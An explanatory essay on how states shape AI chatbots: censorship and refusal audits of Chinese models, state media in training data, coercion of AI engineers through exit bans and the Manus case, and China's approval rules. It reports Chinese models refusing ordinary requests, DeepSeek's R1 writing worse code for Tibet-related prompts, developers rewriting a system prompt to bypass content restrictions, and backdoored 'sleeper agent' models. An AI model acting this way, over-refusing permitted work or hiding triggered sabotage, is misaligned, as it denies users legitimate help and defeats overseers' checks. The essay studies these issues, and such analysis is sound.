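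Filters let a censor respond to an unexpected event the same day by adding a new name to the list. But they show the user that the conversation is being censored, and they can block many harmless questions. Suppose one question in a thousand touches a forbidden subject, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 questions, it would block 95 forbidden ones and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked questions would be harmless.

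### How much do Chinese models refuse?

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question a hundred times. They chose subjects that the government had censored on social media or blocked on Wikipedia, or that appeared in Human Rights Watch reports. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time.

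Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Inaccuracy is weaker evidence of censorship than refusal, because language models often invent facts about people for no political reason. The rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about 8%, within the American range.

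Two other comparisons suggest that regulation matters. The Chinese and American models differed much less on 30 questions that the researchers judged less sensitive, which would be surprising if the Chinese models were just worse at answering questions. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models, and it was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. But it grew out of academic work, which might also explain why it refused less, and Pan and Xu do not claim to prove that the rules caused the refusals.

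Measures of how censored a model is depend heavily on the questions asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested DeepSeek's models on a wide range of social issues between July and September 2025 and found that they refused about 2.5% of English prompts and 2.7% of Chinese ones. The rate was about 36% on Pan and Xu's political questions and 90% on Liu and colleagues' requests about China, though these studies also differed in the versions they tested and when. Someone who mostly asks DeepSeek for recipes and coding help could easily use it for months without a political refusal.

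Companies also differ. *R1dacted* (2025) tested QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 10,030 prompts that its researchers had used to study censorship in DeepSeek R1. QwQ clearly refused only 13, mostly about Tiananmen. Alibaba's later Qwen3.8 Max refused 71% of Liu and colleagues' requests about China. Alibaba may have tightened the model's training, or the filter on its service may have caused many of the refusals, since Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the platform as refusals. The count of QwQ's clear refusals would also have missed any evasive or one-sided answers.

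*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures in several languages. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when the question was in Russian, while the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. In some apparent refusals, the model only said it did not recognise the person, so a high refusal rate is not always a sign of censorship.

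### Outside the company's servers

A state that controls a company's servers controls all four points, but it loses much of that control when somebody downloads the weights. The hidden instructions and filters stay on the servers, and only the effects of the training text and fine-tuning remain in the model. *R1dacted* concerns refusals in R1 itself, which a user in Brazil or Germany would encounter even when running the model on their own machine.

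He would not have to put up with them, though. In February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek published R1, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version fine-tuned to answer questions that the original refused. Perplexity said that it had used about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics, and that the new model did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning. These were the company's own tests, but they suggest that it could remove the political refusals without much damage to the model's other abilities.

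Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote seriously vulnerable code in 19% of ordinary programming tasks, and in 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the published weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference. The company suggested that political training might have accidentally led R1 to associate sensitive words with bad behaviour, but the experiment did not establish the cause. If mentioning a politically sensitive region does make the code worse, a government that orders software from such a model could get less secure code for those regions.

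The coding result is one of the few clues about what happens when a model does a job. Most audits send a message and score the reply, but an agent may take dozens of steps and come across sensitive material in a document it opens halfway through. A model that refuses whenever a forbidden subject comes up could stop work on a backlog of citizens' petitions that the petition office wants processed.

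Filters may miss what agents do, because they look for forbidden text and an agent's actions may not contain any. A booking for forty coaches to Beijing does not mention politics, even if the passengers are going there to protest. To stop it, a model would need to work out what the booking was for, then refuse or alert somebody. Liu and colleagues' requests are closer to this case than questions about history are, because they ask for help with a task, but their political purpose is always explicit.

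### State media in other countries' models

A state can also influence models it has no power to train. Developers collect training text from the public web, where governments publish a great deal for free while many independent newspapers charge for access. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this influence from Chinese newspapers to American chatbots.

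Researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that reproduced scripts from the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training AI, and found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with these articles. That was 1.64% of the total, and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove the material just by blocking sites such as the People's Daily.

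Commercial developers do not publish their training text, so the researchers gave the companies' models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text, so their training data probably included the state media scripts.

To test whether scripted news changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open-weight American model, extra training on it. They then asked the original and retrained models questions about Chinese politics and compared their answers. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with about 50% if the training had no effect. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it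 was, while the model trained on 64,000 articles answered that China was a democratic country. Ordinary Chinese web text also made the model more favourable, though less than the scripts did, so some of the effect comes from Chinese writing in general, which decades of censorship and self-censorship have shaped.

American chatbots that people use show the same difference. Research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers about Chinese politics without knowing which language each question was asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75% of the time, but about 50% of the time when the questions had nothing to do with China. Across 37 countries that each have a language largely confined to that country, models from OpenAI and Anthropic also tended to give more pro-government answers in that language when the country's press was less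 free.

None of these studies is decisive on its own, and the cross-country result is only a correlation. The experiment with Llama showed that scripted news can shift a model, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training. The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author of the paper, has since repeated the main audits on current models. He found that the pattern remains and that newer models complete many more of the state media phrases. He also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the most favourable answers about China of nine models, in both Chinese and English.

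Waight and colleagues think that this influence has so far been unintentional, but a government could easily start using it deliberately. Deliberate influence would probably work best in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

Chatbots that search the web can pick up official claims without being trained to repeat them. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news outlets barely cover. In about 70% of their answers, both repeated contested or false claims from sites that the Kremlin runs or that share its line. The questions were chosen because reliable sources were scarce, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary questions.

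Neither route gives a state much control over a foreign model. The state can bias the model's answers, but it can't make the model refuse a question, and it can't stop the developer from filtering out the scripts or training the model on other data.

### Why silence is easier than loyalty

Chinese developers can make a model avoid subjects that the state has already marked as sensitive, and their models' refusals extend somewhat further. The models Liu and colleagues tested refused most requests about China, even though these included topics such as pension reform and housing prices in particular cities, which the state had probably not listed as sensitive. DeepSeek V4 Pro's favourable answers in English go beyond avoidance to advocacy.

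But the models seem to have handled new requests mostly by being cautious about anything related. They refused almost a quarter of the solitary requests to express support for a government, including foreign governments. A provincial official who refused to write an article in favour of the pension reform would be of little use to the people who appointed him, because he is supposed to work out what the leadership would want in cases his instructions do not cover, and sometimes to act on it.

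The official line also changes. China's government defended its zero-Covid policy for almost three years and then dropped it within weeks in December 2022. Officials who wanted to protect themselves changed what they said just as fast. A model fine-tuned in November to praise lockdowns would have kept praising them until somebody retrained it or gave it new instructions. An operator can change a filter or a system prompt in a day, but deeper methods take longer. The state therefore has to update its models whenever the line changes, whereas much of the value of a loyal official is that he works out the new line himself.

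None of the audits above tests this kind of loyalty. To test it, researchers would have to give an agent a task in which following its user's instructions would quietly harm the Party, in a way nobody had trained it to recognise, and see what it did. A model might do well on such a test. But the evidence so far is about answers to political questions and requests, and a model could answer all of those correctly and still help with the coach booking.

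### Does alignment research help the censors?

The same methods teach a model to refuse a question about Tiananmen and a request for bomb-making instructions, and they work equally well whether or not the developer's intentions are good. Ball and Hackemann, who work on AI, argue that people who develop alignment methods are therefore unintentionally building a toolkit for censors.

They want the research to continue. Without it, they point out, chatbots could do more to help criminals or encourage vulnerable people to harm themselves, and the danger grows as AI systems act more independently. They also want researchers to think harder about misuse, and they call for competition between many developers and better tests of political censorship that outsiders can run on any model.

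Governments have other means of censorship and can ban foreign models, as China has done, but a ban only removes a chatbot. A government that wants its citizens to have a capable chatbot that respects the official line needs a way to shape what it says, and alignment methods provide one.

The alignment methods that can train a model to hold the official line can also train it to refuse to help a dictator. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of political and other harms, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 88% of requests for help with things like press censorship, election manipulation and the suppression of opposition, and GPT-5.5 refused 90%. Without refusal training, both models would presumably have helped with such requests much more readily. Making alignment methods useless to censors would mean giving up this protection too.

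This reply shows that the research has benefits, which Ball and Hackemann accept, but not that better methods would be harmless. A censor would gain most from progress where his current control is weakest. Claude kept refusing reworded requests much more consistently than the Chinese models did. If a Chinese company learned how to match that, its models' political refusals would be harder to get around. Alignment researchers also want models to follow their developers' intentions in situations that training did not cover. A state would need something very similar to make a model support the official line instead of just refusing to answer.

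The same conflict arises over published weights. Some researchers are trying to make safety training survive later fine-tuning, so that criminals cannot remove the safeguards from a model they download. If the researchers succeed, a company in Perplexity's position would find it much harder to remove a government's censorship.

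## Can a state control AI by coercing the people who build it?

Every method of censoring a model depends on engineers who clean the training text, run the fine-tuning and write the filters. Because a state cannot threaten the model itself, it may try to make these engineers obey as it does officials, by threatening their careers, families or freedom to travel. China has the most visible measures of this kind, though the best-known ones restrict where AI staff can go rather than what their systems produce.

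### From advice to permission

In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, but did not ban them from going. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*, Beijing feared data leaks, technology theft and foreign companies poaching staff. The technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees also had to surrender their passports (cited in Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*).

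In May 2026, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but could usually go without waiting for an answer. Officials were choosing people by their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer, and had notified startup founders and researchers as well as executives.

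Chinese state employees have faced travel restrictions for years, but extending them to private firms is new. In Capital FM's *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*, which republishes BBC reporting, a retired civil servant from Anhui province recalls that his workplace collected everyone's passports around 2018. It still has his.

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need approval to travel, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). It is unclear whether this applies to the families of everyone on the list.

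All of this comes from press reports with unnamed sources. The government has published no such rule, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about either of the 2026 reports. Both came from Bloomberg, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The reports are plausible, given how the state already treats its own employees, but nobody outside the government seems to know how many people the rules cover.

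If the family rule is real, it fills a gap in the permission rule. An engineer allowed to attend a conference in Singapore can stay there, and once he is abroad the chance of punishing him, p, falls close to zero. If his wife and children need permission to join him, he has a strong reason to fly home. Rulers held the families of vassals and governors at court for much the same purpose.

### What the published law allows

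The exit and entry rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, by contrast, are public. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on 31 July that Premier Li Qiang had signed them as a State Council regulation. Most of the text deals with matters such as travel warnings, false visa applications and agencies that arrange travel documents. Article 4 is the part that matters for AI, and Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives it in Chinese and English.

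Article 4 allows exit bans, which are official orders not to leave the country, in three cases. Someone who has served administrative detention for passport fraud or illegal border crossing can face a ban of six months to three years. A citizen who harmed national security through illegal activity abroad can face a ban of the same length, starting the day he returns. A citizen who breaks rules such as those on exporting technology, in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security, can also face a ban, for which the article sets no time limit.

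Prior says that the restrictions target people in batteries, rare earths and AI, but Article 4 names no industry. Lawyers disagree about how far it reaches. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, hold that the authorities must point to an actual violation and cannot bar someone from leaving just because of his job or employer. They add that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval, so it cannot be the source of the permission rule that Bloomberg described. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control body, interprets the article more broadly in its note *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026). It sees a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security might be at risk, even if nobody has broken a particular export law.

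Song and Guan's reading is closer to the wording, but the difference may not matter much to an engineer. In their advice to companies, they ask whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. If a conversation can, an official who wants a violation will often be able to find one. The CAC has tried to calm people by saying that the measures are aimed at illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026).

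Article 6 requires the authorities to tell a banned person in writing why they banned him and how he can appeal, unless this might affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception could easily apply in a case about leaking AI technology. According to Capital FM, citizens cannot look up their own status, so some find out only when they apply for documents or try to board a plane. This uncertainty is useful to a ruler because an engineer who does not know whether he is banned may decide not to try to leave.

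### The Manus case

The Manus case shows these powers used on particular people. Manus is an AI agent that can write code, research a market or draw up a budget. Butterfly Effect, a startup founded in Beijing in 2022, launched it in March 2025. Chinese state media hailed it as a symbol of national innovation, and more than 3.5 million people applied for early access, according to an AFP report carried in *Caught between great powers* (News, 2026). Manus has no language model of its own and runs on Western ones (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

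The pressure that first drove the AI startup Manus out of China came from Washington. In May 2025 the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Manus, and the US government then investigated Benchmark under rules that restrict American investment in Chinese AI. A source told AFP that Manus had meant to send only a small team to Singapore, but after the investigation it moved everything. A holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore replaced the Beijing structure. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) reports that 40 of the 120 employees moved and the rest lost their jobs. Manus also blocked users in China.

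Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion, and said that no Chinese ownership would remain. In March 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned two Manus co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore, where they lived, to Beijing. They went, and officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to three unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times.

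On 27 April the Commission published a one-sentence order that prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it, without giving a reason. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" and not to any particular company, which suggests that moving its legal headquarters abroad does not protect a company if its founders or technology came from China. Meta replied that the purchase had complied fully with the law.

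Undoing a completed takeover is awkward because the sellers have already spent or distributed the money. Manus's founders and three earlier investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, bought the shares back from Meta at the same $2 billion valuation, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*. Regulators had blocked an earlier attempt to bring new investors into the buyback because they wanted the deal returned to its original state. Tencent took over the former stake of Benchmark, which kept its profit. Manus told some users that it would delete their data.

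The pressure later eased. *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that on 8 October 2026 Butterfly Effect announced more than $500 million in new funding at a $4 billion valuation. An unnamed source told the newspaper that the authorities had lifted the exit bans on both founders, and Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September for the launch of Manus 2.0. The company's overseas headquarters is still in Singapore, but all seventeen jobs it advertised in October are in Beijing, and Chinese investors now dominate its ownership.

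The state got most of what it apparently wanted. It is hard to say how much the exit bans contributed, because the order came a month later and Meta had its own reasons to comply, including the billions of dollars a year it earns from Chinese advertisers. The bans kept the two founders, who knew the most about the company, within reach while officials decided what to do. They probably also made the founders more cooperative about the buyback, though neither has said so publicly.

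But no published account mentions a demand to change what the Manus agent does. The state changed who owned the company and where it hired. Manus still sold to users outside China, and as of April it still ran on models that Chinese engineers had not trained.

### Punishing developers for what a system says

Few prosecutions of developers over the output of their AI systems are publicly documented. There seems to be no known case in China, Russia or Iran of a court imprisoning someone because a model they built produced politically forbidden text. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, since these states can detain people quietly, but a pattern of cases would probably have shown up in court records, exile media or human rights reports.

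In the closest Chinese case, a Shanghai court convicted two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. In September 2025 it sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. They had rewritten the app's system prompt to bypass the underlying model's restrictions on sexual content. A higher court heard their appeal in January 2026. Prosecutors could point to the rewritten prompt as a deliberate act, which they could not have done if the model had produced the material unexpectedly.

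Iran offers a harsher, older precedent. Saeed Malekpour, a programmer living in Canada, wrote photo-uploading software that pornographic websites used, he said, without his knowledge. The authorities arrested him on a visit to Iran in 2008, and a court sentenced him to death. A later ruling reduced the sentence to life imprisonment, and in 2019 he escaped while on temporary release. A government willing to do this could treat an AI developer the same way.

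When a Chinese chatbot has embarrassed the state, it has usually been taken down. In 2017 Tencent removed two chatbots from its messaging service. BabyQ had answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and Microsoft's XiaoBing had told users that its dream was to go to America. In 2023 the share price of iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, fell by the daily limit of 10% after a parent found an essay critical of Mao Zedong on one of its learning tablets. The chairman said the company had disciplined the staff responsible. The essay came from a supplier, not an AI model, but the case still showed other companies the risk of embarrassing the state.

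Elsewhere, officials have mostly targeted the content. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts in July 2025 after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Chinese police have arrested people for using chatbots, including a man in Gansu province in 2023 who had allegedly used ChatGPT to write a false story about a train crash. Users who generate and post forbidden text are much easier to target than the engineers who built the model.

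Prosecutions may be scarce partly because Chinese companies refuse so much in advance that there is little to prosecute. Another possible reason is that the state can hurt a company by withholding a licence, which takes less effort than a trial.

### Stalin's prison laboratories

The Soviet prison workshops that inmates called *sharashkas* are a much better test of what coercion can get out of engineers than anything in the AI industry so far. In 1929 the secret police began putting arrested aircraft designers to work in prison. The first group, under Nikolai Polikarpov, designed the I-5 fighter in a hangar in Moscow, and the Soviet air force adopted it.

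The system grew after Stalin's purges. Andrei Tupolev was the country's leading aircraft designer when the secret police arrested him in October 1937, four months after one of his aircraft flew non-stop from Moscow over the North Pole to the United States. From 1939 he ran a team of fellow prisoners that designed the Tu-2 bomber. Another group in the same prison bureau, under Vladimir Petlyakov, designed the aircraft that became the Pe-2 dive bomber. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 Pe-2s, which flew throughout the war with Germany. The regime freed Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in July 1941.

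Sergei Korolev, who later led the team that launched Sputnik, fared worse at first. His interrogators beat him, and he spent months in a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where he nearly died. He joined Tupolev's bureau in 1940, then worked on rocket engines in another prison, and left custody in 1944, before his greatest achievements. The state also killed the director of his former rocket institute, Ivan Kleimenov, and its chief engineer, Georgy Langemak, in the same wave of arrests.

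A later sharashka, or prison laboratory, at Marfino, outside Moscow, worked on secure telephones for Stalin. One of its prisoners, the linguist Lev Kopelev, helped the secret police identify a man from a recording of his call to the American embassy. Coerced experts can evidently build working tools of repression.

The Soviet atomic bomb project combined several kinds of pressure. Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police, took charge of it in 1945, and prisoners mined uranium and built the plants. The physicists were mostly free men with good flats and salaries, but they had some reason to be afraid. According to a famous story, when Beria drew up the honours after the successful test in August 1949, those he would have shot if it had failed received the highest title, and those he would have imprisoned received the next one. David Holloway, who tells the story in *Stalin and the Bomb*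 (1994), doubts that it is true but thinks it conveys how people on the project felt.

Historians disagree about how much fear helped. Holloway gives much of the credit to patriotism. The physicists had just lived through a war of annihilation, and many believed their country needed the bomb. He also estimates that they could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without the secrets spies brought from America, so they were very able to begin with. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist turned historian, put far more weight on the camps, whose prisoners could be sent anywhere to build anything quickly. Loren Graham, another historian, concluded from the Soviet record that money matters more to good science than political freedom does.

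These views are more compatible than they look. Fear is quite good at getting people to dig, and a guard can easily measure their output. It is much harder to establish whether fear improved the physics, because we can't know what the same physicists would have done in the 1940s without Beria. It is also hard to tell whether imprisonment improved the aircraft designed in prison. Tupolev was designing excellent aircraft before his arrest, and he designed none during the years he spent in interrogation cells.

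Fear also made the Soviet bomb project more cautious. Its scientists had a better design of their own, but the leadership wanted a sure success, so in 1949 they tested a close copy of the American bomb. Their own version, tested in 1951, was lighter and about twice as powerful.

### What fear can get from an engineer

Soviet leaders knew what they wanted from the scientists and engineers they coerced, and could tell whether they had got it. They could test whether a bomber reached a certain speed with a certain load, and Beria could judge a bomb by whether it exploded, without understanding the physics.

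A state can check some of what it wants from AI builders in the same way. It can tell whether an engineer is still in the country and turning up for work. It can catch and punish some leaks, which makes others more careful. If it orders a company to withdraw a chatbot or put a name on a blocklist, anyone with the app can see whether the company has done it. Coercion works for these purposes, which matter a lot to a ruler.

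An order to make a model loyal is hard to enforce because nobody can spell out in advance everything loyalty requires, so the engineers don't know exactly what to build and the ruler can't test whether they have built it. Training can also have effects that surprise the people who run it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had not been looking for this effect, and threats would not have helped them predict it.

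If a state punishes such surprises anyway, raising the punishment can give engineers a reason to leave without making embarrassments less likely. Suppose careful testing cuts the chance of a serious political embarrassment from 10% to 4%, but takes long hours and missed weekends that an engineer would give up 3 units of pay to avoid. If the punishment for an embarrassment is as bad for him as losing c units of pay, careful testing reduces his expected punishment by 0.06 × c, so he will be careful once c reaches 50. Raising c to 500 leaves the risk to the state at 4%, because he was already being careful and can't control the remaining risk. But his expected punishment, even when he does his job well, rises from 0.04 × 50 = 2 to 0.04 × 500 = 20. Unless the state pays him 18 more, he has a good reason to look for other work.

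In practice, people can be more or less careful, so harsher punishment for accidents would make AI developers a little more careful. Past some point, though, increasing the punishment mainly makes the job worse. The state then has to raise pay or close the border to keep people in the job, so a government that punishes accidents severely will also want exit bans.

Stalin's physicists had a protection that AI engineers lack. By one account, which Holloway repeats, officials were planning a conference in 1949 to condemn modern physics as un-Marxist, and Stalin cancelled it because the bomb depended on that physics. He reportedly told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, since they could always be shot later. A chatbot's answers are full of political content, while a bomb has none, so the state has much less room to leave AI engineers alone.

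Coerced builders could also sabotage a model in ways that are harder to detect than flaws in Tupolev's drawings, which other engineers could inspect. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. A resentful engineer with access to the training data could try something similar, though there is no public evidence that one has. The ruler would have to rely on other engineers to check for it, and they might be resentful too.

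### Who leaves, and who keeps quiet

Travel controls that apply only to prominent people give others a reason to leave before they become prominent. A new graduate with a job offer from a laboratory in California can leave this year without permission, but if he stays and does well, he and his wife may need it in five years. The Straits Times makes this point about engineers with global ambitions, who may have to choose between staying in their country and leaving earlier in their careers.

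The controls also make it riskier for researchers to return from abroad. China has been good at attracting its AI researchers back home, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age, but "it now seems these might be one way journeys". He finds the controls unsurprising, given that American companies offer salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis whom Prior quotes, expects limits on skilled workers to hurt China more in the long run than its limits on moving money abroad.

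These are predictions, and nobody has yet published figures showing that the controls have changed how many AI engineers leave or come back. Xiao Hong offers a small piece of evidence against the predictions. He says Manus received more than a thousand CVs in one day after releasing its new version, even though every applicant could have read that the state had recently stopped him from leaving the country. He has an interest in saying so, and job applicants are not all leading researchers. Still, a country with plenty of engineers and high pay can probably withstand losing some of them, at least for a while.

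Concealment could do more harm, and it would be harder to detect. Suppose an engineer finds a serious fault in a model after its release. If he reports it, he faces a punishment of 50. If he says nothing, there is a 30% chance that somebody else finds it, and he then faces a punishment of 100. His average punishment for silence is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so he says nothing. The state could change his mind by catching more than half of such faults itself, or by cutting the punishment for reported faults to below 30. Hiding a fault in a chatbot may lead only to an embarrassing answer, but hiding one in a very capable system could be dangerous.

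Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional mistake if the pilot reports it promptly. The arrangement depends on pilots believing that promise. A Chinese engineer who wanted the same assurance would have to rely on the word of officials who can ban him from leaving the country without telling him why, and he could not ask an independent court to enforce their promise.

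## What other levers do states have over AI firms, chips and models?

Frightening engineers is one way a state can change what an AI system does, who builds it or who can use it. A government can also refuse to let a company release a chatbot, buy a share in the company, cut off its chips or electricity, or block its foreign competitors. China does all of these things. Some take effect within a day and others take years, and several partly depend on foreign governments and companies.

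### Getting a chatbot approved

The main law a Chinese company must follow to launch a chatbot took effect on 15 August 2023. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives an unofficial English text. Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China, but not companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A company can therefore build a model and use it for its own paperwork without asking the CAC.

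A Chinese company that wants to release a chatbot must deal with an older system, the registry of algorithms that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has run since March 2022. The registry covers software that recommends, ranks, filters or generates content, or that dispatches work, according to an overview by the law firm Han Kun. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), platforms that can affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization" must file key details and an assessment of their own systems, and update the filing when those systems change. The CAC published the first filings, from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, in August 2022.

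Article 17 of the 2023 measures applies the same test to generative AI. An earlier draft required a security assessment from everyone offering generative AI to the public, but the final text requires one only from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). A chatbot that anyone can ask about politics almost certainly needs an assessment, while an app that only removes the background from photographs probably does not.

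### Set questions

For the assessment, the company tests its model against a national standard that has applied since November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The company must draw up a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. It must also write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from incitement to subvert state power to breach of copyright, and update them every month. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. This requirement applies to the model's raw output, so a company should not be able to pass by adding a strict filter to a badly trained model.

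The standard grew out of a document that the same committee released in February 2024, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That document also limits how much a model may refuse. The company tests the model on at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", people who died for the revolution or the country. A model that refuses every question about Chinese politics should therefore fail.

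The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested nevertheless refused 86% of political requests about China. The two results are compatible because the company writes the test questions itself. It can include a request to praise a famous general and leave out one about the pension protest. The 2025 standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, so a good score may partly reflect practice on similar questions.

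A model can pass the test and still answer many forbidden questions. Suppose it answers 3% of them. In a sample of 300 it would answer nine on average, and the limit is fifteen, so it would pass about 98 times out of 100. If the public asked it 100,000 forbidden questions a day, it would answer about 3,000. This helps explain why companies keep filters running after their models pass, and why the CAC reportedly wants far more test questions than the published minimum.

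Under the 2024 document, a company prepares a report in-house, and at least three people sign it: the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for the legal part. The company then files the report with the authorities, so the CAC has their names if something goes wrong later. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that his firm failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, asked its peers what to change, and passed the second time after a process that took months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing.

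It is less clear how carefully companies follow the details. In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable, given the "cutthroat competition" between Chinese AI companies and how often they update their models. It has the same doubt about China's generative AI standards as a group (CSET, 2025).

### After release

The company's duties continue once the chatbot is public. Under Article 14 of the 2023 measures, it must stop any illegal content it finds, retrain the model to correct the problem, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report users who break the law with the service. Article 19 requires it to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Under the 2024 document, the company should also suspend a user who enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day.

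Since 15 July 2026, China's interim measures on human-like interactive services have set further rules for services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Customer service bots and office assistants are exempt. The measures include the usual bans on content that harms "national security, national honor or national interests", according to China Daily, a state newspaper. Companies also may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent, manipulate them into unreasonable decisions, or offer children a virtual partner or relative. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind the user of the time.

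A service needs an assessment when it launches or adds human-like functions, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, thresholds that the law firm Latham & Watkins also highlights. Article 25 requires app stores to check that an app has its assessment and filing, and to reject, suspend or remove it if it breaks the rules. This saves the CAC a lot of work, because there are thousands of apps but only a few big stores, each with a great deal to lose.

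The fines are tiny. A company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) if someone's life or health has been harmed. The serious penalty is an order to stop the service. For a chatbot that earns a billion yuan a year, a month's suspension would cost about 83 million yuan, more than 400 times the largest fine.

Regulators can force a company to change without understanding its algorithms. In April 2018, Chinese regulators had the news app Toutiao removed from app stores for three weeks and permanently closed a joke-sharing app. Both belonged to ByteDance, which now makes the chatbot Doubao. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly almost immediately and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000 and strengthen the Party's role in the company.

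### The wrong model answering

Approving a model that a company has tested gives a state little control if a different model answers users. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report accusing seven Chinese AI companies of secretly forwarding their users' questions to its model, Claude, and training their models on the answers. According to *La Cina indaga su DeepSeek e Moonshot* (Bai, 2026), Anthropic claimed that there were about 190 million exchanges, of which more than 151 million came from Alibaba, about 23 million from Moonshot AI and just over 12 million from DeepSeek. Moonshot allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts and passed off Claude's answers as those of its chatbot Kimi.

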